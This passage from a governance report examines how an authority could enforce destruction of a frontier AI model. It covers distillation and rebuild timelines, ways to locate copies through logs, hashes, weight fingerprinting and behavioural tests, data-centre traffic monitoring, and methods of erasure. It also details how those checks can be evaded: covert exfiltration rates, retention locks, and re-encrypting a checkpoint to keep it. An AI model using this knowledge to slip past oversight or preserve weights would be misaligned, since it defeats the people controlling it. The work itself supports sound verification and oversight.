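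*Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) gives a far lower figure. Making an 8-billion-parameter model by distillation took less than 0.1% of the computing needed to train one of that size from scratch, and the result could match an ordinary 70-billion-parameter model at reasoning. The saving is so large that the 8-billion-parameter model had almost certainly been trained already before distillation began. The figure is still relevant because anyone can download a trained model to start from, but an order that set a limit on computing would have to say whether that earlier training counts.

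Students also lack some of the teacher's abilities. Anson Ho's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026) compares the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with students built on Qwen models. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition, and 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The 32-billion-parameter student scored 72.6% and 62.1%, and the 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 28.9% and 33.8%. Ho would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad set of abilities.

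Ho tentatively concludes that distillation reduces the computing needed for broad abilities by several times, but probably not tenfold. The reduction is much larger for some narrow abilities, such as solving the problems in the MATH benchmark. Under a 10% limit, the same distilled model could therefore count as a copy if the authority tested only mathematics, but not if it also tested general knowledge.

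The outputs may be a bigger problem than the students trained on them. According to Ho, about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1. At roughly 4 bytes of text per token, that is 16 GB, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Other people are likely to have some outputs already from any model that has been on sale. In the advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models. They say Moonshot AI used data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. If that is right, destroying Fable 5 would leave some of its abilities in Kimi K3, and any outputs Moonshot had saved could be used to train later models.

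Developers can limit how much outsiders collect from a model's outputs. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%. Much of the effort goes into hiding the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. In *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, 许 (Xu) reports that in Anthropic's own test, a student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, while a student that saw only summaries scored 71.8%. Summaries still carried over a good deal of skill, and no defence retrieves outputs that people have already collected. Destroying a model before its release would leave much less behind than destroying it afterwards.

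### What remains for rebuilding

An operator that has destroyed every checkpoint, descendant and student could still train the model again from the data, code and configuration. The new weights would normally differ from the old ones, but the abilities would probably be similar.

The training data may be the most valuable part. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho argues that most of the recent gains in training efficiency may come from better data rather than better algorithms. Developers filter their text heavily and often add text written by other models, so downloading the same web pages again would not reproduce the dataset. At 4 bytes each, the K2 Team's 15.1 trillion tokens would take up about 60 TB, which is more than a 14 TB checkpoint but would still fit on the flash drives of two of the machines that Microsoft shows.

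The code and configuration are small and easy to copy. Logs would also help a second team. With the K2 Team's logs, for instance, it would know where the loss had jumped and which remedies had failed. Together, these records would save a great deal of experimentation. Ho reports that MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers, use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. If other developers do the same, someone with the full recipe could repeat the final run with less than half the original project's compute.

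A destruction order cannot erase what the staff know about building the model. After Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, its model for predicting protein structures, a small academic team came fairly close to reproducing it within seven months from limited public information. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, o1, some using several times less computing power for training. People who had built the original model would presumably be quicker. Destroying the data, code and logs along with the checkpoints would still slow them down, but any estimate of the delay would be a guess.

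### How long a rebuild would take

If an operator loses all the weights from a 90-day training run but keeps the data, code, staff and machines, repeating the run immediately would take another 90 days. If the computing needed for the same abilities falls threefold each year, a run started a year later would take 90 ÷ 3 = 30 days, and one started after two years would take 10.

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues and covers only pre-training, with data from 2012 to 2023. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses it to argue that monitoring has to cover more and more computing over time. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives a figure of about 3.5 times a year, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes a guess of about 4 from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

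More recent estimates that include later stages of training are much higher. Ho's best guess is now tenfold a year, with an 80% chance of being between 2 and 50. MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) studies how quickly later developers match an ability someone has already reached, which is close to a rebuilder's task. It finds that the compute needed falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year, depending on the averaging method. Its author expects a factor of 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

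| Yearly fall in computing needed | Length of the repeat run after one year |
|---|---|
| 2 times (low end for both Epoch AI and MIRI Technical Governance Team) | 45 days |
| 3 times | 30 days |
| 10 times (Epoch AI's best guess) | 9 days |
| 20 times (MIRI Technical Governance Team's expectation) | 4.5 days |
| 60 times | 1.5 days |

The bottom rows may be unreliable. In the full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, the yearly fall ranges from about 2 times to about 30,000 times depending on the level of ability, and some of these figures are based on only two or three models. One commenter objected that developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks, which exaggerates the progress, and the author accepted this as an important limitation.

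Even a threefold gain could be too high an estimate for someone repeating a run at its original size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of its estimated efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes whose benefits grow with the size of the run. If that holds more generally, much of the measured progress came from larger runs, and someone rebuilding the model on the same machines would gain less by waiting a year. However, the paper extrapolates from small experiments to runs about 100,000 times larger, so the 88% figure is also uncertain.

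If the operator remains free to train, destroying every copy delays it by about 90 days. Waiting for better methods would not help, because even if they improve threefold a year, each day of waiting shortens the training run by only about a quarter of a day. If a ban on training holds for a year and the operator then breaks it, the delay is 30 days. An operator with a hidden checkpoint would have the model back as soon as it loaded the file.

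Having to repeat the 30-day training run would do more than delay the operator, because a training run is much harder to hide than a copy. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. An authority that watches large clusters would have a month to notice the new run, whereas a hidden copy could operate on a single machine. The operator could instead use a third of the original GPUs for 90 days, which would be less conspicuous but give the authority longer to find the run.

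All this concerns one operator. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best models with published weights had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimated that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If competitors keep training, they could match a destroyed frontier model within months, without a copy of it or help from anyone who built it.

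## How copies could be found

The easiest way to start looking for copies is to read the operator's records. An inspector could trace where a checkpoint went using logs from storage systems, job schedulers, key services and networks.

### Records the operator already has

| Record | What it shows | Who could alter it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage catalogue | Name, size, place and date of every object now in an account | Account administrators, storage provider | Usually until someone deletes the object, unless an older inventory survives |
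| Job and access logs | Which programs ran where, and which accounts read or copied a file | Administrators of the cluster or account | As long as the operator chooses |
| Key-use records | When an account asked the key service to unlock data | Whoever runs the key service | As long as that party chooses |
| Network transfer logs | Which machines exchanged data, when, and how many bytes | Network administrators | Often briefly, because the logs are large |

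Even a strict rule on keeping network records may cover only a few days. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports that the US government used to require civilian agencies at the highest logging tier to keep 72 hours of complete network traffic. It replaced the rule with a risk-based one in May 2026. The old rule would have covered only three days of a 90-day training run, and it never applied to AI developers. An authority's first instruction should therefore be to stop deleting logs.

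Each kind of record also has gaps. A catalogue covers one account, so it misses a copy in another customer's account. An access log can show that someone read a file but not what they did with it. The key service may record only one request from a program that then reads the file many times. Transfer logs show how much data moved but not what it contained, and one more copy hardly changes the volume inside a cluster. The 800-billion-parameter run that Lockwood studied sent about 400 TB a day to shared storage, so an extra 14 TB checkpoint would add 3.5% to one day's traffic, and 2 TB of weights would add 0.5%.

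Records are more convincing when two companies hold them separately. If a developer rents its storage, an inspector can compare the developer's job logs with the cloud provider's catalogue and look for uploads that appear in only one of them. Both companies would have to falsify their records consistently to deceive the inspector. If the developer owns its data centres, the inspector has no second set of records to compare.

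An authority can also make old logs hard to rewrite by collecting a hash of each day's log at the end of that day. This does not catch entries that were false or missing when the log was first written.

### Searching by hash

An inspector who has a checkpoint's hash can hash every file in storage and look for matches. The hashing itself is fast. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) estimates that about 13% of a $4,000 programmable chip could hash 410 gigabits per second. At that speed, a 14 TB checkpoint takes under five minutes. An exabyte, the most that one of OpenAI's storage accounts can hold, would take one chip about 226 days, or a hundred chips a little over two days, if the disks could supply the data that fast.

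A matching hash is practically conclusive, but a failure to match means very little, because a hash finds only identical files. An inspector could also reassemble each weight matrix and hash it separately, in a fixed order. This would find a checkpoint that software had only rearranged, but it would miss a copy that had been converted to lower precision or trained further. The inspector would have to decrypt any encrypted files first.

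### Recognising a model from its weights

Other tests check whether two sets of weights are similar. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents the one with the clearest statistical basis. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of small computing elements called hidden units. Their order is arbitrary, because reordering them along with their connections leaves the model's output unchanged. Training starts from random weights, so similar units in two separately trained models would be in the same positions only by chance.

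The test pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other and checks whether their positions agree. Units in a fine-tuned copy tend to pair with units in the same position in the original, while the pairing for an unrelated model looks random. The test then calculates a p-value, the probability of agreement at least that strong if the models had started from independent random weights.

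Zhu and colleagues tried this on all 210 pairs among 21 models with the same architecture and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. One of the models, Llemma, had received 750 billion tokens of further training, 37.5% as much as its parent, Llama 2. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, derived from Llama 2. An inspector with a file of unknown origin would have much the same task.

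Deliberate changes to the weights can defeat this test. A second test from the same paper compares how the units respond to inputs, and still recognised related models after the researchers retrained entire layers from scratch. It does not give an exact p-value, but its results on 141 unrelated pairs of models were distributed much as true p-values would be.

*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a quicker tool for searching through thousands of files. It reads short blocks of numbers from each weight matrix, always at the same positions for matrices of the same role and size. For a model with 7 billion parameters, it reads 100 to 300 MB instead of about 15 GB and takes about two minutes without a GPU. In a test with eight candidate parents, it picked the right parent for all 13 derived models and matched none of the 107 unrelated pairs. It can also recognise some lower-precision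 copies. A 4-bit version of a Mistral model scored 0.998 for similarity to the original, where 1 is a perfect match, while an unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003.

The tool could not unpack a copy in another 4-bit format, so it produced no result for that copy. It also reported "no match" for a model whose developers had expanded the parent from 32 layers to 48, so an inspector could not rely on "no match" to clear a file. The tool raised no false alarms in 107 pairs, but its false-alarm rate could still be nearly 3%, which would mean close to 300 false leads in an archive of 10,000 unrelated models. An inspector would probably use a quick test like this one to choose files for a slower test.

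*Spanner* (2026) compares several methods on the same 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs, each set to allow at most 1% false alarms. AWM found all 60 related pairs, Spanner 58, HuRef 52, Trace 40 and REEF 18. AWM's developers chose the pairs, which may have favoured their method.

Trace did poorly here, but Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, designed it partly for a different purpose, to recognise models of different sizes from the same series. AWM scored such models about as low as unrelated ones. For a destruction order, that low score may be correct, since a smaller model trained from its own random start is not a copy of the larger one. An authority would have to choose a test that fits its definition of a copy.

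Some methods run the model and look at its internal activity. *AttnDiff* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a model pairs of slightly different prompts and measures how its attention (the weighting of earlier words) changes. With 60 probes, derived models scored above 0.98 for similarity to the original, and models from unrelated families scored below 0.22.

Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, while a frontier model may have more than a trillion. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) lists larger models, merged models, deliberate evasion and chance matches in large collections as topics for further study. A student model distilled from the answers of the model being destroyed has its own weights, so no test of the weights can detect it.

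All these tests also need something to compare a suspect file with, and the authority will no longer have the original once it has destroyed every copy it knows of. Before the destruction, it could make a modelDNA fingerprint to keep for later searches. The fingerprint is only about 1.5 MB when compressed and cannot run as a model.

### Recognising a model from its behaviour

Sometimes an inspector can send questions to a model but cannot see its weights. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for this case, based on the fact that models memorize recent training text slightly better than older text. Developers normally shuffle the text, so its order in training is random. If a suspect model predicts passages from late in a training run better than earlier ones, it very probably comes from that run.

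The test needs a record of the order, and usually the probabilities that the suspect model assigns to each passage. Kuditipudi and colleagues tried it on more than 40 fine-tuned models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The p-value was around one in a hundred million or lower in all but six cases.

They also tested whether text alone could show which model produced it. One method needed only a few hundred tokens, but it involves repeating the last part of training (for instance, the last 1%) on reshuffled data. That requires a late checkpoint as well as the original model, and an order to destroy every copy would remove both. The other method requires no retraining but needs several hundred thousand tokens.

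Another approach is to search for unusual prompts to which a model and its descendants give the same answers. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on five base models and about 700 fine-tuned or lower-precision variants, and reported high detection rates with almost no false alarms. Comparing answers to ordinary prompts is less reliable. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that models trained separately on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its own descendant.

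An operator might claim to have replaced a condemned model with an older one. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a way to check this with 200 requests, for less than $0.16. The inspector runs the older model separately and calculates how likely it would have been to write each answer. When another model wrote 10% of the answers, the test detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It raised false alarms at most 6.9% of the time on 26 honest services. A positive result would show that another model was answering, but not which one.

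Behaviour tests work only on a model that someone is running and that the inspector can reach, so they cannot find a copy on a disconnected drive.

### Hashes collected during training

Cankaya's working paper suggests requiring developers to send the hash of every checkpoint to at least one independent body. The K2 Team's largest run saved about 1,800 checkpoints, so at 32 bytes per hash the whole list would take up less than 60 KB.

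The authority could later pick a hash at random and require the operator to produce the matching file inside an isolated set of computers. In Cankaya's outline, a missing or non-matching file is an outright failure. A matching file might still be random data rather than a real checkpoint. The authority could test this by resuming training from one checkpoint on the isolated computers and checking whether the result matches the next one, provided the operator had recorded enough detail to repeat the arithmetic exactly. If 1% of a list's entries were false, 300 random checks would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of exposing at least one.

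The list proves that each file on it existed by the time the authority received its hash. The operator cannot later substitute a different file, or claim that training stopped at step 20,000 after sending the hash of a checkpoint from step 400,000. But random checks of the list cannot reveal a checkpoint that the operator never listed. The list also doesn't show how many copies of a file exist, because identical copies have the same hash.

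The same challenges would be of little use after a destruction order. Failing to produce a file is a violation during training, but after the order an honest operator would have no file to produce, and a dishonest one could keep the file and pretend to have none.

Checking also creates copies. The operator has to keep checkpoints it might otherwise have deleted, or be able to recreate them. Cankaya recommends at least three separate groups of checking computers, one trusted by the operator, one by the authority and one by a third party, all receiving the same inputs. If those inputs include the weights, the destruction order has to cover these computers too.

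### Recording what leaves the data centre

Counting the copies that leave a data centre would require a record of its outgoing traffic. Cankaya and colleagues propose a device that all data entering or leaving the centre would pass through. It would standardise the traffic's timing and technical labels, so that these could not carry hidden messages, and compute hashes of the content. The authority would receive only the hashes. The operator would store the content and have to produce it on request, so that isolated computers could check whether the operator's declared work accounted for it.

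The operator does not have to trust the authority's electronics, because the hashes travel along a glass fibre that splits the light between the two sides. The operator therefore sees everything the authority receives and can recompute it. For a cluster of 100,000 GPUs serving customers, Cankaya and colleagues estimate at most 1,260 petabytes of stored traffic a year. The disks would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the price of such a data centre. Nobody has yet tested the complete design in hardware, and a software simulation handled only about 39 megabits per second.

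If an operator sent a 14 TB checkpoint to another region, the authority would have hashes of 14 TB of traffic, which the operator would have to explain. Copies that stayed inside the boundary or were carried out on a drive would leave no such trace, so the plan also needs guards and inspections. Cankaya and colleagues designed the device for models serving customers. For training, Cankaya writes, the boundary might have to enclose the whole cluster, or the authority would have to monitor the much faster networks inside it.

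Some traffic will always be hard to explain completely, but limiting its rate also limits how quickly someone could copy a model out. If unexplained traffic cannot exceed 100 KB per second, moving 2 TB of weights would take 20 million seconds, or about 231 days. The 100 KB figure is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it.

| Highest unexplained rate | 0.5 TB (4-bit weights) | 2 TB (16-bit weights) | 14 TB (full checkpoint) |
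|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kilobit per second | 127 years | 507 years | 3,500 years |
| 100 KB per second | 58 days | 231 days | 4.4 years |
| 40 megabits per second | 28 hours | 4.6 days | 32 days |
| 100 gigabits per second (one ordinary data-centre link, unmonitored) | 40 seconds | 2.7 minutes | 19 minutes |

Cankaya considers keeping leaks through radio signals, power lines and similar routes below kilobits per second much more realistic than eliminating them. The 40-megabit figure is Cankaya and colleagues' worst case for a fully used cluster of 200,000 GPUs. Information could leak at that rate because an authority that reruns a model cannot yet reproduce its outputs exactly, so small differences could carry data. Cankaya and colleagues expect exact reproduction to bring the rate close to zero, and some developers can already achieve it under fixed conditions. Until exact reproduction is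 routine, the recording would delay the loss of a trillion-parameter model by days rather than months.

The limit applies to each boundary separately. If ten data centres held the same weights and each could leak 100 KB per second, together they could release 2 TB in 23 days. Over a 90-day run, one data centre leaking at that rate would release 0.78 TB, which is too little for the 16-bit weights but enough for a 4-bit copy. However, the most valuable checkpoints appear late in the run, when less time remains to move them.

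### Preparing before training or starting after the order

An authority that prepared before training would have a dated list of checkpoints, hashes of the daily logs, a record of the sequence of training data and hashes of the traffic across the boundary. When the destruction order came, it could ask the operator to account for each listed checkpoint and each large transfer.

An authority that arrived after the order would have to start from the operator's list and whatever logs had survived. It could still search the disks, fingerprint the declared model, and obtain the cloud provider's records. If the model had been on sale, answers saved by customers could help the authority check that the operator had handed over the model those customers had used. The authority could have the device installed on arrival, but the transfer-time limit would apply only from then on. In the illustration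 above, the 231 days would count from installation, and the limit would not rule out a copy that left during training.

The prepared inspection isn't yet fully available. MIRI's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in 2024 that most of the approaches it covered needed years of research and development. It also argued that physical access can often replace missing technology, and that inspectors could start visiting data centres and counting chips immediately. Physical access would help inspectors find copies still on the premises. To trace copies transferred earlier, they would depend on surviving records and interviews with the people who worked on the training run.

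## How a copy is erased

Once an inspector has found a copy, the operator has to erase it. An ordinary delete command usually takes the file out of the catalogue but leaves the data on the disks for days or months. Operators can erase data faster and more thoroughly, but the right method depends on where the copy is.

### What happens after a delete command

Google Cloud (2024) lets customers ask to delete a single object, a bucket (a container for objects) or a whole project. It aims to mark the data as deleted within 24 hours. A recovery period of up to 30 days may follow, in case the request was a mistake.

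Google then removes the data from its active systems, the disks that serve live requests. In most of its services, this only means marking the space as free and letting new data eventually overwrite it. To overwrite the data immediately, Google would have to rewrite the large tables that also hold data still in use. Clean-up programs do this at intervals instead, and two full rounds generally take about two months from the request. In Google's object storage, where a checkpoint would normally be, Google also destroys the encryption keys, which makes the data unreadable before anything overwrites it.

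Copies in backups take longest to erase. Google makes daily, weekly and monthly snapshots of its active systems, in case a disaster disables a whole data centre. It leaves deleted files in old snapshots until each snapshot expires and newer ones overwrite it. Google commits to finishing the whole deletion process within about 180 days.

| Time after the request | What Google should have done by then | Who might still recover the data, if its key survives |
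|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | Marked the data as deleted | The customer, during any recovery period |
| 30 days | Ended the recovery period | Google, from active systems or backups |
| About two months | Cleared the active systems | Google, from backups |
| 180 days | Let the last backup expire | Nobody, from Google's storage |

Google made these promises, last updated in May 2024, to customers who want their data deleted. Even if Google keeps them, 180 days is twice as long as the 90-day training run in the earlier example, so an operator that was free to train could rebuild the model before the last backup expired.

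### Soft deletion, retention locks and legal holds

Soft deletion marks data as deleted but keeps it recoverable for a set period. *Managing Cloud Storage soft delete at scale* (Noer and Roth, 2024) explains that Google switched it on for every existing bucket, with a seven-day period, because customers so often delete things by accident. Customers can choose any period from 7 to 90 days or switch the feature off.

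A soft-deleted object is unreadable until someone restores it, and it does not appear in ordinary listings, so an inspector who lists a bucket to confirm that a checkpoint is gone would have to request soft-deleted objects as well. The operator also has to change the soft-deletion setting before deleting anything because, according to Google Cloud, an object is kept for the retention period in force when the customer deleted it, even if the customer later turns soft deletion off.

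Customers pay for this storage. Keeping a deleted 14 TB checkpoint for seven days costs about $64 at Noer and Roth's example price of $0.02 per gigabyte per month. The 800-billion-parameter run that Lockwood studied sent 36 checkpoints a day to shared storage. If its developer had deleted them as fast as they arrived, about 250 deleted checkpoints would have been recoverable at any time, and storing them would have cost about $56,000 a month. Noer and Roth suggest switching soft deletion off for short-lived data, which would leave far fewer recoverable checkpoints.

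Microsoft says soft deletion is on by default for accounts created through its web portal, but off for those created with its command-line tools. The retention period can range from one day to a year, and Microsoft recommends at least seven days. Large customers probably create most of their accounts with scripts, so an authority could not assume whether soft deletion was on or off.

AWS's *Deleting Amazon S3 objects* states that deleting an object from Amazon's S3 storage service is permanent unless the customer has turned on versioning, which keeps old versions of each object. With versioning on, a plain delete command only hides the object behind a "delete marker", and anyone with the right permission can restore the object by removing the marker. To delete the object permanently, the operator has to name the exact version in the delete request.

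A retention lock prevents deletion until a set date. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes two modes. In governance mode, users with a special permission can override the lock. In compliance mode, nobody can, including the account's most powerful user, and the only way to delete the object early is to close the AWS account. Companies use these locks, for example, to meet rules on keeping financial records. A legal hold also prevents deletion and has no end date, but any user with the right permission can lift it.

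An operator that had locked a checkpoint in compliance mode for ten years could truthfully tell an authority that it cannot delete the file. The authority could then order the operator to move its other data out and close the account. The operator could also destroy the encryption key, if it controls the key, because the lock protects the object but not the key. Google Cloud's *Destroy and restore key versions* warns customers that destroying a key too early can violate retention rules because the data becomes unreadable. A court order to preserve evidence could forbid both closing the account and destroying the key.

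Locks also make deletion logs misleading. If someone sends a delete request for a locked object without naming a version, Amazon's service adds a delete marker and returns "200 OK", the standard code for success, but keeps the object. A request that names the version returns "Access Denied". An authority that reads the logs should therefore check whether the operator's request named a version, as well as the response.

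### Clear, purge and destroy

The main American guide to erasing storage devices is *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), Special Publication 800-88 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Revision 2, which NIST released in final form in September 2025, distinguishes three levels of erasure.

- **Clear** overwrites or resets every part of a device that an ordinary user can reach. It defeats someone who plugs the drive in and looks for files.
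- **Purge** makes recovery infeasible even for an advanced laboratory, but leaves the device potentially usable. Methods include special erase commands built into drives, cryptographic erasure and, for older magnetic disks, a strong magnetic field (degaussing).
- **Destroy** makes recovery equally infeasible and ruins the device as well.

NIST wrote the guide mainly for organisations that want to keep outsiders from reading the drives they discard or reuse. Under a destruction order, the operator itself may want the data back, and it would have the drive, plenty of time and perhaps a good laboratory. An authority should therefore ask for at least a purge.

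In the July draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against the old practice of overwriting a disk many times with different patterns, which took as many as 39 passes in some procedures. They say that it adds very little protection and that purging or destroying the device is safer. They also prefer erasing a whole device to erasing part of one, because a drive may have moved some of the data, for instance when it replaced a faulty area, and because the special erase commands usually work only on the entire device. This is a problem for an operator that wants to erase one checkpoint from shared disks and keep the rest.

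NIST's guide doesn't give a detailed procedure for each kind of storage. For everything except cryptographic erasure, it now refers readers to the IEEE 2883 standard, National Security Agency specifications, or a standard their own organisation has approved. A presentation from SNIA, a storage industry association, lists a companion to IEEE 2883 for cloud and virtual storage as still under development. Until that is finished, an authority could specify the level of erasure it wants in the cloud but would have to work out much of the procedure itself.

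### What overwriting misses on a flash drive

Overwriting a file on a flash drive may leave the original data in place. Unlike a hard disk, a flash drive cannot write new data directly over old. It stores data in pages, grouped into blocks of perhaps 64 to 256 pages, and can erase only a whole block at a time. When a program changes a page, the drive writes the new version to an empty page elsewhere and records the new location. The old version stays in the chips until the drive erases that block.

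Flash drives also have spare cells that the user can't reach, which help the drive last longer and run faster. Chandramouli and Hibbard give the example of a drive with 1,024 GB of physical capacity, of which the user sees 900 GB. Overwriting all 900 GB could leave up to 124 GB of old data behind.

The local flash drives in a training cluster could retain a lot of data this way. The machines that Vallery and Devaraju describe have 36 TiB of flash each. If that is the visible capacity and the proportion of spare cells matches NIST's example, overwriting cannot reach about 5 TiB on each machine, more than twice the size of a trillion-parameter model's 16-bit weights. Any remains would probably be scattered fragments, and each machine normally saves only its own shard and perhaps a neighbour's. But reading back the visible part of the drives would not show whether any fragments were there.

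Wei, Grupp and colleagues ran the classic experiments on this problem for their 2011 paper, *Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives*. They wrote a recognisable pattern to flash drives, tried to erase it, then took the drives apart and read the chips directly with equipment that cost $1,000 to build.

Researchers tested 12 drives, eight of which listed a built-in command for erasing everything. One of the eight encrypted its data, so the researchers could not tell whether the command had worked. Only four of the other seven erased the data reliably. One returned a success message with all its data intact, and a computer could still open the files normally.

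In tests by Wei and colleagues, overwriting a whole solid-state drive twice was usually enough to erase it, but one drive still held about 1% of the data after 20 passes. Overwriting single files was much less effective. The 13 published procedures they tried left between 4% and 75% of the files' contents on the drives, partly because a drive could make up to 16 stale copies of a small file as it moved data around. Degaussing did nothing to the flash chips, because they don't store data magnetically.

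Fifteen years later, the exact percentages are a poor guide to current drives. None of the 12 drives supported a command, then still in draft, that also erases the spare cells. Chandramouli and Hibbard say that dedicated commands can now cover all storage areas more effectively, but that users have to trust the manufacturer to have implemented them properly. An authority that wanted more assurance could take apart a random sample of drives after the erasure and read the chips, as Wei and colleagues did. This would work only if the drives did not encrypt their data, since any encrypted data left behind would look like random numbers.

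### Destroying the key instead of the data

Overwriting a lot of data is slow. An exabyte, or one full OpenAI storage account, is 8 × 10¹⁸ bits. At 10 terabits (10¹³ bits) per second, overwriting it would take 800,000 seconds, or about nine days. Cryptographic erasure is faster because it destroys only a short key. Chandramouli and Hibbard say this typically takes a fraction of a second on a drive with built-in encryption, however large the drive is.

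In the cloud, there are usually two layers of keys:

1. Before a shard goes to storage, the software creates a random data key and encrypts the shard with it.
2. A separate key service encrypts the data key with a master key. The software stores the encrypted data key with the shard.
3. To read the shard, a program asks the key service to decrypt the data key, and then uses the data key to decrypt the shard.
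4. To erase the shard, the operator tells the service to destroy the master key. Nobody can then decrypt the data key, so nobody can read the shard.

A 14 TB checkpoint with 2,000 shards might have 2,000 data keys, totaling 64 KB, all encrypted with one 32-byte master key. Destroying the master key would make the whole checkpoint unreadable, along with any replicas, erasure-coded pieces and backups that hold only encrypted data, even ones that nobody had found. Other customers' data on the same disks would be unaffected because it has different keys.

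A cloud customer has no direct access to the disks, so it cannot purge or shred them. NIST's July draft therefore says that cryptographic erasure "may be the only viable option" for such storage. If a developer adds its own encryption to the provider's, as OpenAI does, destroying either layer's keys would be enough to erase the copy.

The method works only under four conditions.

Cryptographic erasure depends on the data having been encrypted from the start. Chandramouli and Hibbard warn against relying on it if someone turned on encryption after storing sensitive data, or if nobody knows whether this happened. On a flash drive, the spare cells might still hold an early, unencrypted version. An authority would want to see the encryption settings from the first day of training, which is easiest if it prepared before the run.

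Destroying a key erases the data it encrypts only if every copy of the key is gone. Google Cloud's *Cloud Key Management Service encryption* mentions periodic backups of all key material. AWS warns that a deleted key can survive in backups of the dedicated hardware that some customers rent for their keys, and that those customers have to delete the backups separately. Some customers also import a key that they created elsewhere or keep it with another company, and in both cases the original can outlast the cloud's copy. Google says that a customer who imported a key can restore it after its destruction by providing the same key material again. An employee could also write down a 32-byte key, which is only 64 characters long in hexadecimal. An authority should prefer keys that the service generated itself and never released.

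**No unencrypted copy exists elsewhere.** A server running the model has the decrypted weights in its memory, and perhaps the data key too. AWS says that scheduling a master key for deletion might not immediately affect data keys encrypted with that master key. The operator would have to stop every job that had loaded the checkpoint and turn off the machines. Ordinary memory loses its contents without power, though not instantly. Wei and colleagues mention "cold boot" attacks, in which researchers recovered data from memory chips after the power was off. An inspector should therefore watch the machines for a while before anyone turns them back on.

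The encrypted data stays on the disks after the key is destroyed. A 32-byte key has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, and testing a billion billion of them every second would take about 10⁵¹ years. But Chandramouli and Hibbard point out that the data is only as safe as the weaker of the key and the cipher. A predictable random-number generator would make the key easier to guess, and a flaw in the cipher might let someone read the data without the key. The method used to encrypt the data keys has to be equally strong, because breaking it would expose all of them.

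This last condition became more pressing on December 5, 2026. In *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, the two companies announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards for resisting quantum computers. Those standards cover key exchange and digital signatures, not the bulk encryption of stored files. The companies did not name the weak algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell from the statement whether they include the ciphers that storage systems use.

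If someone breaks a cipher in five years, any ciphertext that an operator kept will become readable, but properly overwritten data will remain unrecoverable. The safest course is to destroy the key first, so that no one can use the checkpoint, and then delete the ciphertext through the ordinary process. The risk shrinks with time, since today's frontier model will probably be much cheaper to rebuild in five years. The cipher needs to stay unbroken only for as long as having the old weights would save someone a lot of work.

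### Waiting periods and shared keys

Cloud companies deliberately slow down the destruction of keys, because a customer who destroys the wrong one can lose all the data it protects.

| Key service | Default wait | Permitted range | When the customer chooses the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 30 days | 24 hours to 120 days; can be zero for keys that can only be imported | On creating the key |
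| Amazon | 30 days | 7 to 30 days | On scheduling the deletion |
| Microsoft | 90 days | 7 to 90 days | On creating the key vault, the container for keys |

Google Cloud's *Key version states* gives the limits on Google's waiting period, and Microsoft gives those for Azure. On all three services, the customer can restore the key during the wait, so a training run whose key is waiting for deletion can still be resumed. An operator that chose Google's 30-day default when it created the key cannot shorten the wait after the order arrives, even if it wants to.

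Key material can also remain in Google's systems for up to 45 days after its scheduled destruction, although the customer can no longer recover it. The total is up to 75 days with the default settings and 46 days with the shortest ordinary wait. An authority that distrusted only the developer could treat the key as destroyed when the wait ends, but one that also distrusted Google would have to allow for the extra 45 days.

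If a master key protects several projects, destroying it could also erase data the operator still needs. Google advises customers to check what a key protects before they destroy it, and to re-encrypt anything they still need with a different key. This would give an operator an opportunity to re-encrypt the checkpoint and keep it, and the key service might not reveal that. AWS says its service keeps no record of how much data a customer has encrypted under a key, and suggests working it out from past use.

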